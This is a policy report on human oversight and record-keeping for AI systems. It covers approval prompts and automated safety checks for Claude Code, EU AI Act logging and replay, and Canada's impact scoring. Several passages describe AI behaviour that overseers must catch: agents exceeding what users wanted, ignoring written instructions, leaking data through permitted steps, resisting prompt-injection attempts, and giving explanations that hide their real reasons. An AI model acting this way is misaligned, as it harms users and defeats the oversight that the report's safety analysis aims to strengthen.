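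Dayos, a Singapore company in the framework's case studies, sorted its internal IT requests by how serious an error would be, whether someone could reverse it and whether human review was realistic. Its agent handles about 60% of requests, such as password resets, without an engineer, and a reviewer checks a sample every two weeks. For another 30%, such as corrections to how two systems exchange data, the agent proposes a fix and an engineer must approve it. The agent does not handle the remaining 10%, which include security changes and releases to production.

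Sorting actions individually can miss harm that comes from a combination of harmless steps. Kaptein, Khan and Podstavnychy (2026), in *Runtime Governance for AI Agents*, give the example of an agent that reads a confidential database and later sends an email outside the company. Each action may be within its permissions, but together they could leak the data. A person asked to approve the email can prevent this only if the request shows where the email's contents came from. Kaptein and colleagues therefore want software to follow the agent's whole sequence of actions and call in a person when the combination looks risky.

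### How people answer approval requests

Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, originally asked for permission before it ran commands or changed files. Users accepted 93% of these requests, according to Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (August 2026) put the figure at 97%.

Most commands are probably harmless, so a high approval rate doesn't prove that people are careless, just as a low override rate doesn't prove it in hiring. To test whether people notice dangerous commands, Anthropic commissioned an experiment with 1,053 paid testers working on coding tasks. At some point in each session, the researchers replaced the text of one request with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers, or 13.6%, rejected it. Testers caught about 17% of the dangerous commands that appeared early in a session but about 5% of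 those that appeared after 50 or more requests.

Many users stop answering approval requests as they gain experience. A summary of an earlier Anthropic study on jc-aiwiki reports that new users let Claude Code run with full automatic approval in about 20% of sessions, rising to over 40% among people with at least 750 sessions. But experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, with the rate rising from 5% to about 9%. They seem to have moved from approving each step to watching the work and intervening when something looked wrong. The Greek Courier's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), a repost of the study, adds that manual approval was the default setting, so part of the rise in automatic approval may come from users changing the setting to suit their preferences.

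### Does approving everything defeat the purpose?

Critics of constant approval argue that it leads people to approve requests automatically. Kaptein and colleagues say that a fleet of agents produces more requests than people can meaningfully review, and that approval works best when a policy requires it only for selected actions. The experiment supports them on an important point. If people become less attentive with every request, asking them about harmless commands makes them more likely to approve a dangerous one.

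Fatigue explains only part of the problem. Even early in a session, testers missed about 83% of the dangerous commands, so asking less often would not have been enough. Real users might do better, because the testers were not working on their own projects and had little to lose. What people are asked to approve may also matter. Claude Code users reject 39% of the plans the agent presents, compared with 3% of individual requests. Some of those rejections will reflect a different preference rather than a danger, but they show that people read plans.

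Unreliable review can still be worthwhile when errors would do enough harm. Suppose one command in 1,000 is dangerous and each request takes five seconds to answer. At the testers' average detection rate, people would stop about one dangerous command for every ten hours of answering requests. After 50 requests, when detection falls to 5%, stopping one would take almost 28 hours. Ten hours of review is reasonable to protect a company's only copy of its customer records, but not to protect a scratch file.

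The case against requiring users to approve every action therefore depends heavily on the alternative. Anthropic's alternative is "auto mode", in which a second AI model checks risky actions in place of the user. Since August it has been the default for new Claude Code sessions on most of the company's plans for individuals and teams. In the experiment, auto mode blocked 89% of the dangerous commands and did no worse in long sessions. Among real sessions that Anthropic's safety systems had flagged, 6.3% of those with manual approval contained a seriously harmful action that the user hadn't explicitly requested, compared with 2.4% of those in auto mode. This comparison is weaker evidence than the experiment, because users chose their own mode and may have used manual approval for different kinds of work.

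An automatic check needs a threshold too. In Anthropic's earlier tests, a quick and cautious first filter blocked 8.5% of harmless actions and missed 6.6% of dangerous ones. Adding a slower second check cut the false alarm rate to 0.4% but raised the miss rate to 17%, a figure based on just 52 real cases in which the agent had gone beyond what its user wanted. Anthropic accepted the extra misses to get far fewer interruptions, and acknowledged that the automatic check could be a step backwards for someone who carefully reviews every action. If the check blocks three actions in a row or 20 in a session, the system goes back to asking the user.

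In another of Anthropic's results, an outside company tried to hijack the agent with malicious instructions hidden in material such as web pages, and none of its 720 attempts succeeded against models running in auto mode. If the attempts were independent, the 3/*n* rule would put the success rate below about 0.4%. But the test used 72 scenarios, ten times each, and runs of the same scenario are likely to end the same way. Counting each scenario only once, the upper limit is about 4%.

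The evidence supports dropping approval for routine actions when a good automatic check can replace it, but not for payments, permanent deletions or production changes, where one missed error can do more harm than months of interruptions. Anthropic still advises users to review high-stakes changes to production systems.

Those remaining reviews have to be better than the ones in the experiment. Article 14 of the AI Act doesn't specify how an agent should ask for approval, but IMDA recommends short requests that make the risk clear, and a written justification for the riskiest actions. Tencent's coding agent, another of the framework's case studies, explains complex commands and any side effects in plain language. IMDA also says an agent should be unable to proceed if its supervisor is unreachable. It advises organisations to enforce such limits in the system itself, because an agent may ignore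 a written instruction.

IMDA suggests tracking how long reviewers take to respond and how often they override the agent. Someone who approves a complicated database command in one second has probably not read it. An organisation can detect such approvals only if its logs record each request, the reviewer's response and the time between them.

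## Logs under the EU AI Act and what it takes to replay a decision

The AI Act's rule on logs is short and general, so providers mostly decide whether to log details such as response times.

### What the Act requires

According to the European Commission's *Article 12* page, a high-risk system's automatic log must be able to record events that are relevant for three purposes:

1. Identifying situations in which the system may present a risk to health, safety or fundamental rights, or may have undergone a substantial modification. For a credit model, this could be a sudden rise in refusals of applicants under 25.
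2. Helping the provider monitor the system after the sale, for example by showing that its predictions are getting less accurate.
3. Helping the deployer monitor the system in use. A bank would want to know that the model spent an afternoon scoring people without data from the credit bureau.

The article does not say what an entry has to contain, so a provider could argue that hourly totals of approvals and refusals are enough to notice when something goes wrong, even though nobody could find an individual applicant in them. The aai-institute's *Record-keeping* page, a guide for engineers, suggests practices such as giving every dataset and training run a unique identifier, so that a model can be traced back to the data behind it.

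The Act sets minimum log contents only for remote biometric identification. The log must show when each period of use started and ended, which reference database the system searched, the input data that led to a match, and who verified the result under the two-person rule. If a stadium's cameras wrongly match a visitor to a banned fan, an investigator can find the image and the names of the two guards who checked it. The minimum does not include the guards' conclusions or the strength of the match. It also leaves out searches without a match, so there may be no record of a banned fan whom the system failed to recognise.

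Providers and deployers must each keep the logs under their control. Article 19, which the Future of Life Institute's *Article 12* site reproduces, requires providers to keep them for a period appropriate to the system's purpose and for at least six months, unless other EU or national law provides otherwise. Article 26(6) sets the same minimum for deployers. A bank that runs a credit model on its own servers will hold most of the logs, whereas a provider that hosts the model will hold many of them. Banks and other financial institutions keep these logs with the records that financial services law already requires.

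The July 2026 amendment left Articles 12, 19 and 26 unchanged. But according to EUR-Lex, the EU's database of laws, the Commission's new power to relax requirements for regulated products covers Articles 12 and 19, though not Article 26. The Commission must adopt the details by 2 August 2027. The maker of an AI medical device might therefore get lighter logging duties, while the hospital using the device would still have to keep whatever logs the device produces.

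The Act does not require replay, which means reconstructing a past decision from records. Article 12 requires only a level of traceability "appropriate to the intended purpose of the system". The provider must keep its technical documentation for ten years, but no provision expressly requires it to keep a working copy of each version of the system. If a borrower asks in 2029 why the model refused a loan in 2028, the bank may be unable to reconstruct the decision even if it followed every rule on logs.

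### The two draft standards

Two standards are meant to make Article 12 more precise. ISO/IEC 24970, *Artificial intelligence — AI system logging*, is an international standard for logging events in AI systems. The European standard prEN 18229-1 refers to it and adds what the AI Act requires. *Two standards, one architecture* (Smith, 2026) explains that the European and international standards bodies have divided work this way since 1991 to avoid duplication.

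Smith wrote on 5 June 2026 that the international standard had just reached its final draft and that the European one had gone out for public enquiry. Neither appears to have been published by early December. The iTeh Standards catalogue lists publication dates of 30 May 2027 for the European standard and 14 June 2027 for the European edition of the international one, about half a year before the rules on credit and hiring start. The European standard could arrive sooner if CEN and CENELEC skip its formal vote.

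In prEN 18229-1, an event is any change of state or circumstances, including an expected change that does not happen. For example, if a bank's system is supposed to send every loan refusal to a loan officer for review but sends one straight to the applicant, the missing review is an event. The provider must choose which events to log based on how the system could harm people, and must reconsider that choice over time. Separate clauses cover events that point to a risk, events that may indicate a substantial modification, and events that providers and deployers need for monitoring.

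The draft also sets levels of traceability based on the harm a system could do. The provider answers questions about each hazardous situation it has identified, and the answers determine which extra requirements apply. If the harm is irreversible, for example, the provider must keep logs until people could have identified the harm and traced its cause, which for some systems would be much longer than six months.

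Its definition of traceability comes closer to replay than anything in the Act. Logs must make it possible to reconstruct "a sufficient account of how the system was functioning". The account is sufficient if an authority or the provider can verify that the system matched the version on the market and stayed within its intended purpose. This is a product safety test that does not mention the applicant, and a system can pass it while treating a particular applicant badly.

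The international draft is more about engineering. In the November 2025 version in the iTeh Standards catalogue, three kinds of event trigger a log entry. Some occur during normal operation, such as a user's request, its outcome, a software error or an unusual input. Automated monitoring detects others, such as an attack, unwanted bias, or inputs unlike those the system was built for. The rest are human actions, such as a loan officer overriding a recommendation.

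Most of the information the system should record after a trigger concerns faults. VDE's *EU AI Act* (2025), a summary by the German electrical engineering association, lists error codes, their severity, failed operations, retries, fallbacks and recovery steps, along with timestamps, component identifiers and, where privacy permits, user IDs. These records would help an engineer find out why the model crashed, but would help less with an unfair loan refusal, because a model that misjudges a reliable borrower usually runs without any error. The draft also lists inputs, outputs and decisions as things a log "can" include, but in a standard that word expresses a possibility rather than a requirement.

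According to the draft, developers cannot fully know what is worth logging until the system is running. The draft requires the provider to justify its criteria for choosing events, the accuracy of any timestamps and what happens when the log's memory is full. Even for timestamps, it uses "should", which in standards means a recommendation. VDE says that organisations should keep long term only the logs needed for legal or regulatory purposes, and give outsiders access only if they can protect the data and delete them when no longer needed.

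### One log record for a refused loan

A log with an entry for every decision would be more useful in an individual dispute. In this invented example, a bank uses a system built on a large language model. The system reads a loan application and the applicant's bank statements, looks up the bank's lending policy and recommends a decision. A loan officer then approves or refuses the loan. The applicant, a self-employed electrician, wants €12,000 for a van.

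| Field | Entry | What someone can check with it |
|---|---|---|
| Time | 14 March 2028: request 10:42:07, recommendation 10:42:19, decision 10:43:01 (UTC) | The order of events, and that the officer took 42 seconds |
| System and model version | Loan assistant 4.2; model build of 3 February 2028; instructions version 17 | Whether this version passed the tests |
| Input | Fingerprints of the application form and three bank statements; originals in the loan file | Whether a document produced later is the one the system read |
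| Settings | Temperature 0; maximum answer length 800 tokens | How the model chose its words |
| Retrieved documents | Lending policy version 12, section on irregular income | Which rules the model had in front of it |
| Output | "Refuse. Income too irregular for repayments of €310 a month." | What the officer saw |
| Confidence | 0.81, below the bank's threshold of 0.90 | Why the case went to an officer |
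| Reviewer | Officer 2217 | Whom to ask, and whether they had the training |
| Override | None | Whether the officer changed the result |
| Reason | "Agree with recommendation" | Whether the officer added anything |

A fingerprint, or hash, is a short string of characters that a standard calculation produces from a file. Changing one digit in a bank statement produces a completely different fingerprint, and nobody can turn the fingerprint back into the statement. Logging the fingerprint instead of the statement keeps the applicant's spending out of the log. But the log is of little use if the bank deletes the loan file, because the fingerprint can only be used to check a document the bank still has.

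The version field needs more than the product name, because the same assistant can behave differently after a change to the underlying model, the bank's written instructions to it or the software that searches the policies. A provider that records only "Loan assistant 4.2" might not notice that its supplier had replaced the model.

The reason field is the weakest part of this record. "Agree with recommendation" shows little more than that the officer pressed the right button. Requiring a longer explanation might not help, because an officer in a hurry can paste in the system's own explanation. The recorded time of 42 seconds is harder to fake, but it does not show whether the officer spent it reading.

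### Reading a decision back and running it again

People use "replay" to mean either reading back what the log recorded, step by step, or running the same system again on the same inputs to see what it does.

Reading the record is often enough to find a mistake, without replaying the decision. In the loan example, suppose the bank had replaced version 12 of its lending policy on 1 March with version 13, which lets self-employed applicants average their income over two years. The record shows that the system was still using version 12 two weeks later. The bank can now look for every other applicant whose record contains version 12 after 1 March.

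Whether the mistake changed the result is a different matter. The bank statements might have led to a refusal under the new policy as well. To find out, the bank would have to run the system again with version 13 and everything else unchanged, and for that it would need:

- the exact model and the surrounding software, including the instructions and search tools
- the original application and bank statements, not just their fingerprints
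- both versions of the policy as they stood at the time
- any replies from outside services, such as the credit bureau's answer that morning
- the settings and, if the model chooses its words at random, the starting number, or seed, for its random choices
- ideally, the same type of chips and the same versions of the software libraries that did the calculations

During a replay, replies from outside services have to come from the log, because if the system asks a credit bureau again, it will get today's answer. The replay must also not repeat any actions. If an AI agent emailed an applicant in the original run, the replay should give it the recorded "message sent" reply without sending another email.

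Replaying a decision is fairly easy with a traditional credit model. If the model adds up points for income, debts and repayment history, anyone with the formula and the inputs can recalculate the score years later. Replay is harder with a language model, and hardest when the bank's supplier uses another developer's model over the internet. If the developer withdraws that model, nobody outside the developer can run the decision again. Under the amended Article 25, the supplier and the developer must agree in writing on the information and technical access the supplier needs to comply with the Act. Since the Act does not require replay, they can comply without agreeing to preserve old models.

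### Different answers at temperature zero

A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. At each step it scores every possible next token. The temperature setting controls how much chance affects the choice, and at zero the software always takes the highest-scoring token. The same question should then always get the same answer, but in practice it often does not.

The cause is rounding. Computers store numbers with limited precision, so the order of addition can affect the result. With four significant digits, 1,000 plus 0.4 rounds to 1,000, and adding another 0.4 still gives 1,000. Adding the two small numbers first gives 0.8, and 1,000 plus 0.8 rounds to 1,001. A language model performs billions of such additions for each token. If two tokens have almost equal scores, a tiny difference can change which one scores higher, and the rest of the output depends on which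 one the model chooses.

But the computer would still give the same answer every time if it always added the numbers in the same order. The American AI company Thinking Machines Lab explained why the order often changes in *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025). A server processes many users' requests together in a batch, and the size of the batch affects how the chips divide up the sums. A loan applicant's result can therefore depend on how many other people were using the server at that moment.

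The lab measured the effect by sending an open-weight Qwen model the same request about the physicist Richard Feynman 1,000 times at temperature zero. It got 80 different answers, and the most common one appeared 78 times. All 1,000 responses were identical for the first 102 tokens. At the 103rd, 992 continued that Feynman was born in "Queens, New York" and eight that he was born in "New York City".

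The lab then rewrote the key calculations so that they add numbers in the same order whatever the size of the batch. All 1,000 answers were then identical. The change made the model slower, and in a test with a smaller model, a job that had taken 26 seconds took 42, about 62% longer. Developers of SGLang, a widely used program for running language models, soon built on this work and reported an average slowdown of about 34%. vLLM, another such program, added a similar mode. A provider that runs its own model can therefore replay its answers exactly if it accepts the slowdown, but a customer of a hosted model depends on the host to offer this.

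Exact replay may matter less for a loan than these results suggest, because two answers that differ in wording can make the same recommendation, just as "Queens" and "New York City" are both correct. In close cases, though, the recommendation itself can change. If the bank runs the electrician's application again and the system recommends approval, the original record may still be accurate. The bank should then run the application 100 times. If 97 runs recommend refusal, the original result was typical, but if only 55 do, the system was almost as likely to recommend approval, and the electrician has a good argument that the officer should have spent more than 42 seconds on the application.

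### Showing that nobody changed the log

A bank accused of discrimination has a motive to alter its records, and so does an employee who made a mistake. Article 12 doesn't mention tampering. The international draft requires organisations to identify what they need to do to protect the integrity of their logs, which leaves the method open. One common method is a hash chain, which uses the same kind of fingerprint as the input field in the loan record:

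1. The software calculates the fingerprint of the first record and stores it.
2. It adds that fingerprint to the second record before calculating the second fingerprint, adds the second to the third record, and so on. Each fingerprint then depends on every earlier record.
3. At regular intervals, say every night, the bank sends the latest fingerprint to someone it doesn't control, such as an auditor or a timestamping service.

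To check the log, the auditor recalculates the chain and compares the result with the fingerprint it received. If someone has changed the officer's 42 seconds to 420, the fingerprints of that record and every later one no longer match. Without the third step, an administrator could change the record and recalculate the whole chain in a few seconds, and the new chain would look valid.

A hash chain makes changes visible but does not prevent them. It also cannot show that a record was true when the software wrote it, or that the software recorded everything. If the bank's system never logs the cases in which it fails to find the current policy, the chain will not reveal that they are missing. An employee can also rewrite the day's records without detection before the next nightly fingerprint.

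Storage cost is a poor reason not to keep a log of this kind. If a bank makes 10,000 decisions a day and each record takes up 20 kilobytes, the log grows by 200 megabytes a day. Over six months, or 183 days, that comes to 1.83 million records and about 37 gigabytes, which would fit on an ordinary phone. The fingerprints for the chain, at 32 bytes each, add about 59 megabytes. Ten years of records would take up about 730 gigabytes.

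The documents behind the decisions need much more space. At five megabytes of scanned statements per application, six months of documents would take up about nine terabytes. A bank can still afford that, and will probably store most of these files anyway. Building the log, protecting it and having someone read it costs more than storage.

### The list for automated cars

UN Regulation No. 157, which covers automated lane keeping systems, is an example of a more specific logging duty. These systems steer, accelerate and brake on motorways without the driver's constant attention. A car with such a system must have a recorder that stores specified events, including switching the system on or off, a request that the driver take over, an emergency manoeuvre, a detected collision and a severe failure. The AI Act's logging rule does not apply directly to cars, which have their own approval laws.

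| | Most high-risk systems, AI Act | Remote biometric identification, AI Act | Automated lane keeping, UN Regulation 157 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Events to record | Those relevant to three general purposes | Periods of use, and searches that led to a match | A fixed list |
| Data for each event | Not specified | Start and end times, database, matching input, people who verified the result | Type of event, reason where relevant, date, time, software version |
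| Accuracy of the time | Not specified | Not specified | Within one second |
| Protection of the record | Not specified in Article 12 | Not specified in Article 12 | Readable after a severe crash, and protected against manipulation |

The car rules can be this specific because they have a narrow purpose. After a crash, police and insurers first need to know whether the driver or the system was in control, and a few accurately timed events are usually enough to tell. The AI Act has one article for credit scores, exam marking, asylum applications and factory robots, and a single list of events would fit few of them well. An early proposal for the European logging standard, on the website of BSI, the British standards body, records support for a similar "blackbox" approach, in which a system stores its data to be retrieved when needed.

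The Act's breadth explains why Article 12 has no common list of events to log, but not why only biometric identification got its own list. Most decisions about people involve the same few facts, such as the software version, the input, the output, the reviewer and the final result. Legislators could have required systems used for credit, hiring and benefits to log these facts without applying the same rule to factory robots. Instead, each provider chooses which events to log, and may have little incentive to record facts that could help someone sue its customers.

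However, a list does not guarantee an explanation. A car's recorder can show that the system was on and that it began an emergency manoeuvre at 14:05:31, but it does not have to record why the software took so long to recognise a stationary lorry.

### When a complete log does not answer the legal question

A log shows what a system did, but a court usually has to decide whether those actions were lawful. The record of the electrician's loan could contain every number the model calculated without establishing whether the decision was lawful.

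Discrimination is the clearest case in which a person's own record may not help much. If the electrician believes the bank refused her because of her ethnic origin, her record probably doesn't mention ethnicity. It can show whether the model relied on her postcode, but not that most people in that postcode belong to one ethnic group. She would need to compare her treatment with that of similar applicants. That would require thousands of other people's records, which she has no general right to see, and data about ethnicity that the bank may never have collected.

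An equality body is in a better position because, under the July amendment, authorities that protect fundamental rights can ask a market surveillance authority for documentation that exists under the AI Act, in a machine-readable format. The market surveillance authority must obtain it from the provider or deployer where necessary. If this includes logs, as the broad wording suggests, an equality body could compare refusal rates by postcode across all 1.83 million records, which would be impossible with a log of hourly totals.

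Under the reasoning in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), a bank could give the electrician her complete log without explaining its decision. In that case, a mobile phone company had refused a customer a contract costing €10 a month after an automated credit check. The Court of Justice of the European Union held that the customer had a right to an intelligible explanation of how the procedure had used their data, and that neither a complex formula nor a detailed description of every step would be enough.

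The Court suggested that it might be enough to tell people how far different personal data would have changed the result. The electrician might learn, for example, that the system would have recommended approval if her monthly income had varied by less than 30%. The bank cannot get this from the log, so it has to run the system again with different inputs. This makes the second kind of replay legally useful, even though the AI Act does not mention it.

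A language model can write a paragraph explaining any refusal, but these explanations are unreliable. *Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (Turpin et al., 2023) tested models with example questions arranged so that the right answer was always "A". The models became more likely to choose "A" on new questions, and their explanations almost never mentioned the pattern. Much more capable models have appeared since then, but a logged explanation such as "Income too irregular" still proves only that the model wrote it.

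A log may also fail to show whether a person really made the decision, which data protection law can require. One 42-second review is ambiguous, because the officer may already have known the applicant's file. A year of equally quick reviews without an override would be more informative, but a court would still have to ask people what the officer's instructions were and what happened to colleagues who disagreed with the system.

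None of this justifies logging less, because without the record the bank would not have discovered the outdated policy and nobody could rerun the case. A provider should choose which fields to log based on the disputes it expects. The draft standards start instead from hazards and technical events, so they will produce logs that are good for finding faults but less certain to help with an applicant's claim.

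### Keeping logs long enough, but not too long

The log of a lending system contains sensitive information about people who never became customers. The GDPR allows an organisation to keep personal data only as long as it needs them for its purpose, and people can ask for their data to be erased. The AI Act sets a minimum retention period for logs but no maximum, and the July amendment repeats that data protection law still applies.

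During the first six months, the bank's legal duty to keep the logs usually doesn't conflict with the right to erasure, which has an exception for data that the law requires an organisation to keep. *AI Logging under the EU AI Act*, an article on the German data protection blog datenschutz notizen, calls the six-month minimum a "legal baseline" for deciding how long to retain data. However, both retention rules give way if other law, "in particular" data protection law, provides otherwise. A bank could hardly use this exception to delete everything after a week, but it may have to remove details from the log that serve no purpose, such as the names of the shops in a bank statement.

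The bank has to justify keeping the logs after six months, which is when the applicant may need them most. In Ireland, someone who accuses a lender of discrimination normally has six months to bring a complaint, which the authorities can extend to twelve. If the bank deletes each record on the first permitted day, the evidence could be gone by the time the complaint arrives. People often take longer than that to suspect discrimination, because a single refusal rarely looks suspicious until they hear about others. Where the harm is irreversible, the draft standard prEN 18229-1 would require the provider to keep logs until someone could have identified the harm. The draft counts interference with fundamental rights as harm even if the person affected is unaware of it.

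The amendment allows the AI Office to order companies it supervises to retain all the data it considers necessary for an investigation. However, the Office supervises few lenders' systems, and an order cannot recover records a bank has already deleted.

Removing a record from a hash chain breaks the chain, so the usual solution is to store personal data separately, where it can be deleted, and put only its fingerprints in the chain. When the bank deletes the electrician's bank statements, the fingerprints remain and an auditor can still verify the rest of the log. The fingerprints may count as personal data if the bank can still link them to her, but they reveal much less than the statements.

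Once the statements are gone, nobody can run the electrician's case again. A bank could reduce this problem by keeping the full records for as long as someone can bring a claim, restricting access to them in the meantime, and suspending deletion as soon as an applicant complains. It could keep the software version, the recommendation, the officer's decision and the time for longer, under a code instead of a name. From these it could still find out years later that the system had been using the wrong lending policy, but it might no longer be able to notify her.

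## Government departments: Canada's scored impact levels and the US rules for high-impact AI

Canada requires federal departments to keep working copies of a system's old versions, which the AI Act does not expressly require of anyone. Under the April 2023 text of the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's Directive on Automated Decision-Making, a department that uses proprietary software to make or support decisions must obtain every released version and keep it safe. It must also retain the right to test the software for an audit, an investigation or a court case. A Canadian refused a benefit two years ago should therefore have a better chance than an EU bank's customer of getting someone to rerun the decision.

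Canada's directive and its American counterpart, a White House memorandum on federal AI, both bind government departments, but they sort systems by risk differently. Canada adds up points from a questionnaire, while the US asks a legal question about how much a decision depends on the system's output. In both countries, the department that wants to use the system supplies the answers.

### The status of the Canadian directive

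The directive is an instruction from the Treasury Board to departments, not an act of Parliament. Canada has no general AI statute to back it up. *SCITUS* (2026), a paper on Canadian AI governance, recounts that Bill C-27, which might have provided one, died when Parliament was prorogued in January 2025. In a French-language law article, Mabkhout writes that government directives are important for guiding officials' discretion but lack truly binding legal status. The Treasury Board can respond to a breach with any measure that the Financial Administration Act allows, but no independent body enforces the directive.

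Canada's Directive on Automated Decision-Making has applied to new systems since April 2020, and to older ones once a department significantly modifies them. The Treasury Board last amended it on 24 June 2025. According to Button's *Responsible AI in the Canadian Public Sector*, a guide from a firm that helps governments with impact assessments, departments had until 24 June 2026 to make their existing systems comply.

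The directive applies to pilots that affect real clients, because they count as being in production. National security systems are outside its scope, though departments should still follow as many of the requirements as they safely can, according to the Government of Canada guide. A department that cannot meet a requirement may ask the government's Enterprise Architecture Review Board for an exception after the department's senior officials have approved the request.

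### How Canada calculates an impact level

Suppose a department plans to use software that reads disability benefit claims and recommends whether to approve them. The department fills in the Algorithmic Impact Assessment at the start of the design phase and again before the system goes into production. The current questionnaire, on a Government of Canada page updated in May 2026, divides the points as follows.

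| Area | Questions | Maximum points |
|---|---|---|
| Project | 10 | 22 |
| System | 9 | 17 |
| Algorithm | 9 | 15 |
| Decision | 1 | 8 |
| Impact | 20 | 52 |
| Data | 16 | 55 |
| **All risk questions** | **65** | **169** |
| Consultations | 4 | 10 |
| De-risking and mitigation measures | 37 | 67 |
| **All mitigation questions** | **41** | **77** |

The points for the risk questions add up to the raw impact score. These questions cover matters such as whether the system uses personal information, how long the effects of a decision last and whether they are reversible. The mitigation questions ask what the department has done about the risks, for example whether it has consulted the people affected, keeps audit trails and offers a way to challenge decisions.

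The department deducts 15% from the raw score if the mitigation score is at least 80% of its maximum, which takes 62 of the 77 points. Below that, the mitigation score has no effect. The result, as a percentage of 169, determines the impact level. A system that scores 25% or less is in Level I, meaning that it should have hardly any effect on people. Level II (moderate impact) starts at 26%, Level III (high) at 51% and Level IV (very high) at 76%.

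The deduction is 15% of the raw score, not 15 percentage points. A published assessment from Public Services and Procurement Canada, the government's purchasing department, confirms this, since its raw score of 54 became a current score of 46 (54 × 0.85 = 45.9). That assessment qualified for the deduction with only 38 mitigation points, far too few today, so it must have used an earlier questionnaire.

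Now suppose the disability software has a raw score of 98 points, or 58%. With 61 mitigation points, its score stays at 58%, which puts it in Level III. One more mitigation point reduces the score to 98 × 0.85 = 83.3 points, or 49.3%, which puts it in Level II.

### What each level requires

The table shows the main duties in the April 2023 text, except for the approvals, which follow Button's description of them after the June 2025 amendment. The amendment may have changed details in the other rows.

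| | Level I | Level II | Level III | Level IV |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Peer review | None | At least one expert; publish the review or a summary | Same as Level II | At least two experts; publish the review or a summary |
| Notice | None | Plain-language notice wherever the service is offered | Same, plus published documentation about the system | Same as Level III |
| Explanation | General explanation of common results, published | Explanation to each client refused a benefit or service, or subject to regulatory action | Same as Level II | Same as Level II |
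| Human decision | Not required | Not required | People must be able to intervene during the process, and a person must make the final decision | Same as Level III |
| Staff training | None | Documentation on the system | Documentation and completed courses | Documentation, recurring courses and proof of completion |
| Approval before use | None in the 2023 text | Deputy head | Deputy head | Treasury Board |

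If the disability software were rated Level II instead of Level III, the largest change would be that an officer no longer had to make the final decision. The software could refuse claims alone unless the law on the benefit requires an official to decide. The department would also no longer have to publish the extra documentation or send its staff on courses. It would still need an outside expert, a notice to claimants, an explanation for each refusal and the deputy head's approval. The 2023 text did not require that approval at Level II, so the amendment has reduced what a department gains by moving down a level.

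This is a strange way to reward good practice, because a department can earn the deduction with consultations, audit trails and an appeal process, and then do without the officer who might have prevented the wrong refusals. An appeal helps only claimants who know they have grounds and have the energy to pursue it, and people claiming a disability benefit may lack either.

Peer review is also weaker than it sounds. The Government of Canada's 2025 guide to peer review confirms that Levels II to IV require it and that a single expert is enough for Levels II and III. Under the directive, the department must consult the expert and publish at least a summary of the findings before the system goes into use, but it doesn't have to follow the advice.

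Treasury Board officials also wanted more monitoring. The Government of Canada's *Text changes to the Directive on Automated Decision-Making* (2024), a draft of the 2025 amendment, proposed that departments test for accuracy as well as bias. Departments would also record complaints, unexpected effects and every officer override, and use these records to correct problems. Before launch, they would send the Treasury Board Secretariat a summary of how the system was fair and effective. The government's *Progress on AI in government* page reports that the final amendment strengthened transparency, senior accountability, testing and monitoring, but doesn't give the wording. If the duty to record overrides is in the final version, Canadian departments would have to collect figures that the AI Act doesn't expressly require.

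### Where the score can go wrong

The 15% deduction can lower a system by one impact level. Raw scores from 26% to 29% drop to Level I, which requires neither peer review nor notice. Scores from 51% to 58% drop to Level II, and scores from 76% to 88% drop to Level III, which does not require the Treasury Board's approval. A system that qualifies for the deduction reaches Level IV only if its raw score is at least 152 of 169 points, so very few systems with good safeguards are likely to need that approval.

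The weights are also debatable. Questions about data carry slightly more points than questions about the impact on people. A system that scored the maximum on both "decision" and "impact" would have 60 points, or 36%, and could still be in Level II. A system with such serious effects would probably score many points elsewhere, because it would use sensitive data or serve vulnerable people, but a simple formula that cut off someone's income using very little data might not.

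The instructions tell departments to choose the lowest-scoring option when they don't know an answer, so a system can score lower because the department knows less about it. For example, the disability software might have 87 points, or 51.5%, with three of those points coming from a question about how it works or whom it affects. If the department didn't know the answer, the score would fall to 84 points, or 49.7%, and the software would drop to Level II. Departments that buy closed systems from suppliers are especially likely to have such gaps in their knowledge.

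The questionnaire is public, so departments can also see how each answer changes the score. A team that lands just above a cut-off at the design stage knows how many points it must lose to fall below it. This is often useful, because the easiest way to lower the score may be to collect less personal information. But the team could also lower it by describing the impact as "brief" instead of "ongoing". The public may see only the final assessment, so a sudden drop from the design-stage score could go unnoticed.

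In one published assessment, the Government of Canada gave a raw score of 30, with no deduction, to a machine-learning model that helps officers prioritise Employment Insurance cases. That score put the model at Level I, so the directive required no peer review, no notice to claimants and no direct human involvement. The model is meant to find cases in which a recalculation would not change the benefit, so that officers can spend their time on the others. This is sensible if the model is right, but if it is wrong, a claimant may not get a correction they are owed and may never know that software set their case aside. The department chose to add random manual spot checks, which probably protect claimants more than anything the directive required at Level I.

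### How many Canadian systems have an assessment

Nobody outside government can easily calculate what share of the systems that need an assessment have one. The Canadian government published its first AI Register in November 2025, and *Bureaucratic Silences* (Das, Tessono and colleagues, 2026) analysed all 409 systems listed. Of these, 39% (about 160) were in production and 44% were in development. About a fifth used personal information, and a quarter of the entries did not specify their data.

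The register can't be compared directly with the list of published assessments. Many of its systems are internal tools, such as chatbots and transcription software, that make no administrative decisions and so need no assessment. It also includes systems from the Canada Revenue Agency, which the directive excludes. The fields that Das and colleagues list include the developer, data sources and results, but not the impact level or whether the directive applies.

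One entry in the register describes software that highlights "essential details" for officers who review employers' applications to hire temporary foreign workers. The government's scope guide covers systems that summarise a client's information for an officer deciding on eligibility, so this software probably needs an assessment. Employers and workers cannot tell from the entry whether one has been done.

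The register is incomplete. Canada has more than 200 federal departments and agencies, but only 42 organisations appear in it. Officials assembled this first version from existing sources, such as published assessments, answers to parliamentary questions and access-to-information requests, and have promised a better one. A system that no department has disclosed would be missing from both the register and the list of assessments.

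In an August 2024 review, the World Privacy Forum's *AI Governance on the Ground* found that nearly half of the published assessments concerned the immigration department. This may be largely because immigration officers make so many decisions, but other departments may also have been slower to publish.

Das and colleagues are more critical of what the register leaves out. Its entries describe what the software can do and how much time it saves, but rarely how staff learn to interpret its results or what they do when it is wrong. Their conclusion that the register could turn accountability into a "performative compliance exercise" goes a little further than a study of register entries can support, since the researchers did not observe how departments work. An assessment may describe human review more fully, but the people most likely to need that information, such as rejected claimants, would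 have to know that the assessment exists.

### The US test for high-impact AI

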